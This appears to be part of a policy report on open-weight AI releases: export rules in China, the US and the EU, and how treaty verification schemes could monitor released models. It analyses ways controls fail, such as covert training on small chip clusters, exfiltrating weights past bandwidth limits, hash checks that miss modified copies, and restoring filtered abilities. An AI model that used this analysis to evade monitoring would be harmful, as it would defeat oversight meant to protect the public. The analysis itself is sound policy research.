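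The draft may have caused these decisions, as the timing suggests, but the companies could also have made them earlier for other reasons. The ministries began preparing the revision in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* cites two Chinese lawyers who compared the October text with a first draft from several months earlier and found that officials had taken up several of the companies' concerns. Some developers therefore probably knew roughly what the revision would contain while they were still training their autumn models. Z.ai took precautions with GLM-5.3 in August, reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. This was before the public draft but possibly after the private one.

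The content of the draft is more informative than the dates. A company that publishes a model with strong offensive abilities risks breaking an export ban, and the ministry offers no automatic licence in that case. This gives Tencent and Moonshot a clear reason to reduce those abilities. Alibaba has much less reason to withhold Qwen, because the ministry has promised automatic licences for open-sourcing large models, and DeepSeek and MiniMax completed open releases in the weeks after the announcement.

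Alibaba had commercial reasons to withhold the weights. It sells cloud computing, and customers who cannot download its best model must pay to use it. It had also kept some flagship models closed before the draft, including Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025. Uncertainty about the final rules may have contributed, but the Qwen decision is weak evidence that export controls lengthen the lag.

Even for the hacking abilities, the draft was not the only possible cause. American companies had been restricting their most capable cyber models for months, and a company with customers abroad would not want to become known for helping attackers. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point where they could do harm. That same month, China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards.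 All of these influences pushed in the same direction as the draft, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each one mattered.

Reducing a model's abilities also restricts attackers less than withholding its weights. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk. Testers would have to try to reverse the reductions in Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss's refusals, to learn how well they work.

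### The American dispute of July 2026

In the United States, the argument began with Kimi K3 and reports that officials might restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led an industry letter against such restrictions, published on 24 July as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to PPC Land (2026), 77 organisations signed it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the signatories included Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, and that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline.

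The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and systems used by the American military. They argue that open models strengthen competition, give more people access to advanced AI and let customers adapt it. They also argue that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access favours defenders over attackers.

The comparison with open-source software works well for access and competition but less well for safety. When programmers find a flaw in such software, they can publish a fix that protects everyone who installs it. But an attacker who wants to use a model's dangerous ability has no reason to install a safer version and can keep using the old one.

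Amodei replied in the post that Anthropic published three days after the letter. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control, and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Such a ban would protect American developers from competition, but criminals would still download the files.

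He disagreed about defence, citing biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while building a defence would take years at best. The signatories can point to the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that a commercial model's guardrails blocked Hugging Face's investigation, so the company turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2. Both sides could be right, because software companies can repair a known flaw in days or weeks, but nobody can design, test and distribute a vaccine that fast.

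Amodei sees growing agreement on his proposal for mandatory testing before release, and recent proposals would exempt less powerful models built by start-ups and researchers. The same testing rule would affect closed and open-weight developers differently. If a closed model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, its developer could still release it as a service, adding classifiers and monitoring users. Users can remove any safeguard from an open-weight model, so the developer of an equally capable one would have to eliminate the ability or withhold the weights.

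If the regulator judged each model with the protections that would survive its release, mandatory testing would cap the dangerous abilities of open-weight models while closed models could keep improving. That may be the right result, since the open version would be more dangerous. But it also explains why companies that don't want to publish anything harmful suspect that testing would restrict their business. The letter's signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and The Decoder reports a claim that OpenAI kept lobbying against open weights after signing the letter.

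### American and European rules

In July, the Trump administration was considering mandatory safety tests for frontier models as part of a wider framework, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Backs AI Safety Tests Over Blanket Ban*. The administration had already been testing Chinese open-weight models through CAISI, including Kimi K3 before its weights were released. CAISI could warn the public about what it found, but it had no authority to make Moonshot change or delay the release. The US government could require tests of models that American companies develop or use, but Amodei acknowledges that it would need the Chinese government's cooperation to make tests a condition of publication in China.

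American officials can more directly influence how long followers take to catch up. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced an interim rule on advanced chips for data centres abroad. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that exporters need a licence if a centre might provide large amounts of computing to companies from restricted countries. The rule also extends licence requirements to Thailand and several other countries. It closes the kind of route Moonshot allegedly used. If the rule works, it will slow the training of Chinese models whether or not their developers publish the weights.

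The European Union has binding rules for open models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers from some paperwork if they publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open licence. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of these models must test them (including by simulating attacks), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

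The largest Chinese models are above that threshold. Kimi K2.5 was below it, though the European Commission can also designate smaller models. European rules therefore cover more of today's open-weight models than a threshold of 10^26 would. But several of the duties depend on the developer still controlling the model. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a systemic risk, but if the weights are public, the developer can only take down its own copy, and a Chinese company with no business in Europe might not do even that.

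### How many developers must hold back

Suppose that developer j takes c_j months to match a closed model, and then holds the weights back for h_j months. The public gets the capability as soon as any developer publishes, so the lag is the smallest of the sums:

L = min_j (c_j + h_j)

If every developer but one permanently withholds its model weights, the release of a comparable open model is delayed only until the remaining developer builds and releases one. The others' restraint still helps if that developer is far behind them, but it gains only a month if the developer is a month behind.

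In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3's weights came out 41 days after GLM-5.2's, and Kimi K3 was better at hacking. If Z.ai alone had never published GLM-5.2, attackers would have waited at most six weeks longer for an open-weight model at least as good at hacking. Z.ai would have given up its users and publicity for that delay.

A voluntary norm has to hold in many companies at once. ChinaTalk's survey of model sizes includes seven Chinese developers with models near or above a trillion parameters. If each independently had a 90% chance of withholding a dangerous model, the chance that all seven would do so is 0.9^7, or about 48%. For that chance to reach 93%, each would have to be 99% reliable. The temptation to release grows as others comply, because the last company to offer a strong open model has that market to itself. DeepSeek's fame in January 2025 showed start-ups how much attention an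 open release could bring.

All seven companies answer to the same government, so their decisions are not really independent. If Beijing enforced a ban on open releases, it would be deciding for all of them. This is the best reason to think that the lag depends on policy and could change quickly. The October draft falls short of a ban, because officials promise to approve most open releases automatically, but it creates the registration system that a stricter policy would need.

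If only China restricted open-weight releases, developers elsewhere could still publish theirs. Meta and OpenAI have both released weights before, and an American company could take over the users that Chinese developers gave up. The US and Chinese governments together could cover most of the developers near the frontier, though each would want a way to check that the other was complying. A company in a third country would then need enough chips to train a strong model, which would make defection slower and easier to notice. But stolen weights would need no training, and keeping more models closed would make theft more rewarding.

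Even if every developer held back from releasing weights, the lag would eventually end, because training keeps getting cheaper and smaller actors could eventually train an equivalent model themselves. Governments and developers can therefore choose a lag of between a few months and a few years.

### What restriction would cost

The loudest objections concern businesses. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Harry Godfrey, who heads a group representing nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups, called a ban an "existential threat" to hundreds of companies. He meant a ban on using open models, including those companies already rely on. If developers only stopped publishing new weights, the start-ups could keep their current models but would miss later improvements. If the frontier keeps its recent pace on Epoch AI's index, holding every release for six months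 would put open-weight users about 7 points further behind, nearly doubling their present gap.

Some users cannot easily switch to a closed service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya mentions people who analyse sensitive data, work in regulated professions or test the security of systems with the owner's permission. A hospital may be unable to send patients' records to another company, and a closed model may refuse a security tester's requests. Closed models also limit research. O'Brien and colleagues could test whether filtering survives further training because they controlled their models' weights, and outsiders who want to repeat such work on a frontier model need its weights.

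Smaller countries would lose some independence, because a government or company can keep running weights it has downloaded whatever Washington or Beijing does, whereas a foreign provider can cut off a service overnight. The US government had Anthropic's Fable withdrawn in 2026, which gives other countries a concrete reason to worry. Under the Chinese draft, foreigners could still use restricted models as a service. Access would depend partly on diplomacy, since the ministry promises easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China supports.

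These drawbacks vary with the kind of restriction. When Alibaba withholds Qwen's weights, every potential user goes without them, including the great majority who have no interest in hacking. When Tencent weakens Hy4's offensive abilities, the change mostly affects security testers, while translators and accountants lose nothing. Delaying publication by a few months makes everyone wait but gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have the model, provided that no other developer publishes an equivalent one first.

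## How verification proposals deal with released models

If the United States and China both stopped their developers from publishing dangerous models, each government would want proof that the other was doing so. Four detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on training runs and large data centres, where inspectors can count chips. Anyone can copy published weights, so it is less clear what inspectors could do about them.

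### What the four proposals cover

Scher and Thiergart ask how two governments could check each other when either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. To confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run, they favour limiting the connections between chips. A group of, say, 128 chips could exchange data at full speed but would have only a slow connection to everything else. The group could still serve users, because text answers contain little data, but it could not share the constant weight updates that training across many groups requires. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training, the long first stage of training, partly because its size is easy to define. They expect substantial danger to come later from post-training, which is any training after that stage, and from running existing models.

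A RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months to train a model or deploy it on a mass scale, and deliberately excludes smaller-scale activity. For example, states might agree to test each frontier model for help with weapons of mass destruction before anyone deploys it widely. Inspectors would confirm that a state's declared computation matches what its chips did, and that the state has no undeclared computation. They could use six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. States could start using the last three fairly soon, but the first three, which are technical, need more research.

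Harack and colleagues cover agreements to share knowledge, transfer resources, pool resources, prepare for emergencies and regulate AI. They think states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but one scheme for this would use special monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre to check the results without exposing secrets. They also say that a state sharing knowledge with another has to tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse it, and that better verification reduces this risk only slightly. This applies well to open release, because a developer who publishes weights gives them to everyone and cannot choose the recipients.

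The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, submit the code and data for review, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

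| Proposal | What it covers | Main checks | Existing or released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Location of chips, large training runs, tests of models | Chip tracking, limited connections, re-running declared work | Inference can be monitored if the weights stay in secured data centres |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Development and mass deployment on thousands of chips | Six kinds of evidence, from chip features to whistleblowers | Smaller-scale use is outside its scope |
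| Harack and colleagues | Five kinds of agreement, including rules for data centres | Monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data centre | Misuse by recipients remains the main limit on sharing knowledge or resources |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^22 FLOP, chip clusters and some research | Inspectors, chip registers, interviews | Post-training above 10^23 FLOP is banned, but use of released models continues |

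The draft treaty has no article on publishing weights. It forbids states from publishing prohibited research, and an appendix suggests that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models that could help with biological and similar weapons. A developer who trained a model lawfully could therefore publish its weights. A company that trained a powerful closed model before the treaty took effect could apparently do the same, since publishing involves no new training. States might argue that this breaks the general ban on activities that "materially advance toward ASI", but an explicit rule on publishing weights would be better.

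### Every released model was once a training run

The best reply to the argument from open release is that somebody must train a capable general-purpose model on many chips before anyone can publish it. Distillation doesn't avoid this, because it requires a strong base model as well as a teacher model. If an agreement binds every developer able to carry out such a training run, it also determines which models can be released. Inspectors would then have to watch a few dozen companies before the weights exist, rather than pursue millions of downloaders afterward.

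The evidence on training computation supports this reply if the threshold is low. DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 each took between 3 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A ban on training above 10^25 FLOP would have allowed all three, while the draft treaty's ban above 10^24 would have prevented them. Scher and colleagues chose a level slightly below that of the best models of August 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms. Developers would therefore have to give up a kind of training that many of them already do.

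The reply is weaker for specialised biological models. AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold. The draft also encourages drug discovery research and allows exceptions for medical technology. This makes sense for a treaty about superintelligence, but it leaves some of the models that worry biosecurity experts unrestricted.

For general-purpose models, the reply has three gaps.

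### Weights that are already public

No agreement on future training can recall a model that people have downloaded. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights, and said that preventing their use was not feasible. They accepted this because the models of August 2025 did not seem very dangerous, and they thought nobody could use them to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much.

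This assumption has become less plausible for misuse, though not for superintelligence. GLM-5.3, public since August 2026, can build complete exploits without human help. An agreement signed now could prevent more capable successors, but it could not take that ability away from anyone who already has the model's files. The draft treaty would therefore be much better at achieving its own aim than at preventing the spread of hacking tools.

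Scher and colleagues write that once a model can cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments must control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. They see this as a reason to stop early. Each new release of a dangerous model adds to what an agreement would have to tolerate.

### Developers outside the agreement

One developer still free to train and publish models can supply everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the same level in a couple of years.

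Parties to the treaty would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that had not joined, to deny them the means for forbidden training. Those countries could still rent computing from data centres in member countries, where inspectors would watch for such training. If a country went ahead with it anyway, the parties could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the equipment. They would presume that any unauthorised training run above the treaty's limits was an attempt at superintelligence, so an outsider training a large open-weight model could become a target.

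The first part of this plan is believable because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite chip controls. An outsider would need far fewer to match the compute used to train the largest Chinese models, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. With 10,000 H100s, this would take a little over three weeks at the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, or about ten weeks at the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3.

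Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with 10,000 such chips, but are unsure whether they can find those with 1,000. A developer with only 1,000 chips would need between eight months and two years for the same run. It could therefore train a model in secret, but other states would have time to notice, and frontier models would improve in the meantime. If a company then published its model, the parties would know that somebody had evaded their controls, but they could not undo the release.

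I expect enforcement to be the harder problem. A government might bomb a data centre to prevent what it believes could be human extinction, but it is much less likely to do so to prevent another open-weight model six months behind the ones its own companies sell.

### Later improvement with little computation

The draft treaty treats any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. It bans such training above 10^23 FLOP and requires a report above 10^22. The ban would stop a programme like the one Wallace and colleagues imagined for gpt-oss, which could use 6 × 10^23 FLOP or more. Other changes take too little computation to require even a report. Teaching R1's reasoning to a 32-billion-parameter model took at most a quarter of the reporting threshold, and restoring filtered knowledge took about a thousandth of it.

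The ban is also hard to enforce near its limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most that anyone may own without monitoring, would take two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit on new training, but only about 73 days to reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training. A group could therefore exceed the post-training limit on unmonitored hardware by running it for a few months.

Some improvements need no training, because somebody may find a better way to prompt an old model or connect it to other software. Scher and colleagues want the treaty's technical body to keep track of such discoveries, and they would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. To verify the restrictions, inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. This seems feasible for the roughly 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues count at leading AI companies,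 but much less so for the people who experiment with open-weight models, since Hugging Face alone had 8 million users in 2025. Most of them will never discover anything important, but inspectors could not tell in advance which ones would.

### Why monitoring every copy requires closed weights

States might respond by regulating how people use models. For example, they could require every copy of a dangerous model to run with a classifier that blocks help with weapons. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors would then have to establish that they know about every running copy and that each known copy has the required safeguards.

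If M copies of a model run under monitoring and U copies run elsewhere, the monitored share is M/(M + U). Inspectors can keep U close to zero only by controlling where the weights go. Suppose a model as large as Kimi K3 exists in one data centre, and inspectors limit outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second. That is enough for roughly 300,000 tokens of text a second, but a thief would need two weeks to send out the 1.56 terabytes of weights. Cameras and searches at the doors would guard against people carrying the weights out on disks. Once the weights are published, U could be ten or ten thousand, and watching the known copies more closely would not help inspectors find the number.

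Scher and Thiergart suggest other ways to keep track of copies, but most of them also fail once the weights are public. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them, but this is pointless if an unencrypted version is available. A central data centre could carry out one essential step of the model's computation so that nobody could run the model without that data centre, but a published model includes every step.

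The exception, which could in principle work after release, is to build restrictions into nearly all the world's AI chips so that they block a particular model or report its use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would give strong guarantees, because some chips would be outside the system. The chips would also have to detect modified copies. A simple check that compares hashes, which are short codes calculated from the weights, would miss these copies because changing a single weight changes the hash.

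### What inspectors can still see after release

Large-scale inference remains visible because it needs large data centres, no matter who trained the model. A state that wanted to run an open-weight model as thousands of automated researchers or intelligence analysts would need many chips for a long time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is about this kind of activity. Checks on such use would matter to governments that fear a rival will gain a decisive lead.

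Public weights make one of these checks easier. Inspectors can repeat a sample of the declared work to confirm that the chips did what their owner claims. If the model is closed, its weights are among a country's most closely guarded files, and they have to be brought into a data centre that both sides trust. Inspectors already have the weights of an open model, though users' questions and documents would still need protection.

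Observing a computation is not enough to determine whether it is harmful. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one is not being used for dangerous work. For example, limits on the connections between chips are designed to allow text inference, so a data centre that passed inspection could still run a dangerous public model.

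Inspectors looking for thousands of chips, or even for 17, would not detect small private use of a released model. In the intrusion that CrowdStrike analysed, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Reading a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses, so a model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion, would need about 10^20 FLOP to read them all. One H100 could do that in about 29 hours at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for training, or in a few days at a more realistic speed.

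The draft treaty would affect some private use of the very largest models, because its limit on unmonitored clusters applies to memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, less than the size of Kimi K3's files. Running K3 entirely in fast memory would therefore require a cluster that the treaty says must be declared. GLM-5.3 has fewer than two trillion parameters, so at four bits each its weights would take less than a terabyte and fit within the limit. If compressing them that far did not damage the model too much, GLM-5.3 would be easier to run unobserved than K3, even though it is the more dangerous of the two for hacking. Even for K3, the treaty would only require monitoring of the chips, and running an existing model on them would remain legal.

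### Weights that anyone can inspect

Open release also has an advantage for verification. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China, after the 2026 Beijing summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for agreement between the United States and China. Researchers anywhere can download a public model and check whether it meets a standard. Neither government has to trust the other's account or let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

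Released models are easier to test than closed ones. Scher and Thiergart list three difficulties in testing closed models: evaluators have to confirm that they are testing the same model that the developer uses, both sides have to protect their secrets, and the tests have to measure what matters. The first difficulty almost disappears for a public model, since evaluators can compare the hash of their copy with that of the published files. As for secrets, only the test questions still need protection. The third difficulty remains, but public weights help because many teams can test the model over many months, fine-tune it as an attacker would, and look for abilities that it conceals in ordinary tests.

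If the United States and China agreed that no open-weight model should give useful help with dangerous viruses, even after a certain amount of further training, researchers in each country could test every release from the other. These tests would soon expose a false claim of compliance. Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group, which could later draw up shared standards and perhaps agree on abilities that no model should have. They warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards to harm the other's industry. Public tests would limit this a little, because outsiders could repeat them.

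The obvious limitation is that researchers can inspect public weights only after publication, when nobody can recall them. Discovering a violation might embarrass the developer or lead to penalties, which would discourage further violations, but the dangerous model would remain available. Governments could require developers to submit the weights for testing a few weeks before release. That would bring back the need for secrecy and trusted evaluators, though only for those weeks. Moonshot let the British and American institutes test Kimi K3 as a hosted model before it published the weights, so companies may accept some version of this requirement.

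Researchers can learn little from a model's weights about how the developer trained it. They can count the parameters but not the training tokens, so they can't calculate the training computation from the files. If a treaty limits training computation, inspectors still need the training records or an account of the chips used.

Private transfers are the more serious problem. A company could give its weights to an army, a friendly government or a criminal group without publishing anything, and outside researchers would have no file to test. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might uncover the transfer, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the value of whistleblowers depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5, whereas one person can copy a disk, so a transfer may have far fewer potential whistleblowers than training does.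 Loke and Casper themselves describe the channels for spreading open-weight models as often impossible to monitor. Chinese companies make 41% of the models downloaded from Hugging Face, even though China blocks the site.

### One dangerous model under two agreements

An example shows the difference a release rule makes. Two rival states have signed an agreement. In month 0, a company in one state finishes a closed model, trained with 10^26 FLOP, that crosses an agreed danger threshold for hacking. It plans to sell access from month 3. A company in the other state is developing an open-weight model with the same ability and would normally publish it in month 6.

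Suppose first that the agreement covers only training. Developers must declare every run above 10^24 FLOP and let inspectors test the resulting model. The inspectors discover the dangerous ability in month 0, so both governments have six months to prepare. Without inspections, they might have learned of it only when the company began selling access, leaving them three months. In month 5 the inspectors test the rival's model and find the same ability. They can warn both governments, but the agreement gives nobody the right to stop the weights from becoming public in month 6.

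Now suppose the agreement also forbids developers from publishing or handing over the weights of any model that crosses the threshold. Events are the same until month 5, when the rival company has to keep its model closed, though it may sell access with safeguards. Other developers can still distil part of the ability from either service. How long the public has to wait for a model with the full ability depends on what else happens.

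| Circumstances | Month of public release, training rules only | Month of public release, training and release rules |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer able to train such a model has signed | 6 | About 31 |
| Only the United States and China have signed, and the next developer is two years behind | 6 | About 24 |
| A developer outside the agreement is nine months behind | 6 | 9 |
| The rival company's state has not signed after all | 6 | 6 |
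| A thief publishes the first model's weights in month 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Somebody improves an older public model to the same level in month 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the computation needed for the ability falls sixfold each year, then after the 31 months in the first row a developer could train an equivalent model with 10^24 FLOP, which it would not have to declare. A faster fall would shorten that period. The second row uses Scher and colleagues' estimate of how long an agreement between the two countries would hold without wider enforcement.

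The release rule can therefore add about two years or nothing. It adds most when the agreement includes nearly everyone who could train the model. The reply that released models come from large runs depends on the same condition. The rule does not prevent theft, so the states would also need rules on how companies guard their weights. Otherwise a company could leak its own model and claim it was stolen. Tests of the published files might show which company trained the model, but not who released it.

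The release rule also depends on the checks on training, because a government that learned of a dangerous model only from its publication would be too late to stop the release. In the example, inspectors know from the declaration of the rival's training run which model to test in month 5, while its developer can still withhold the weights.
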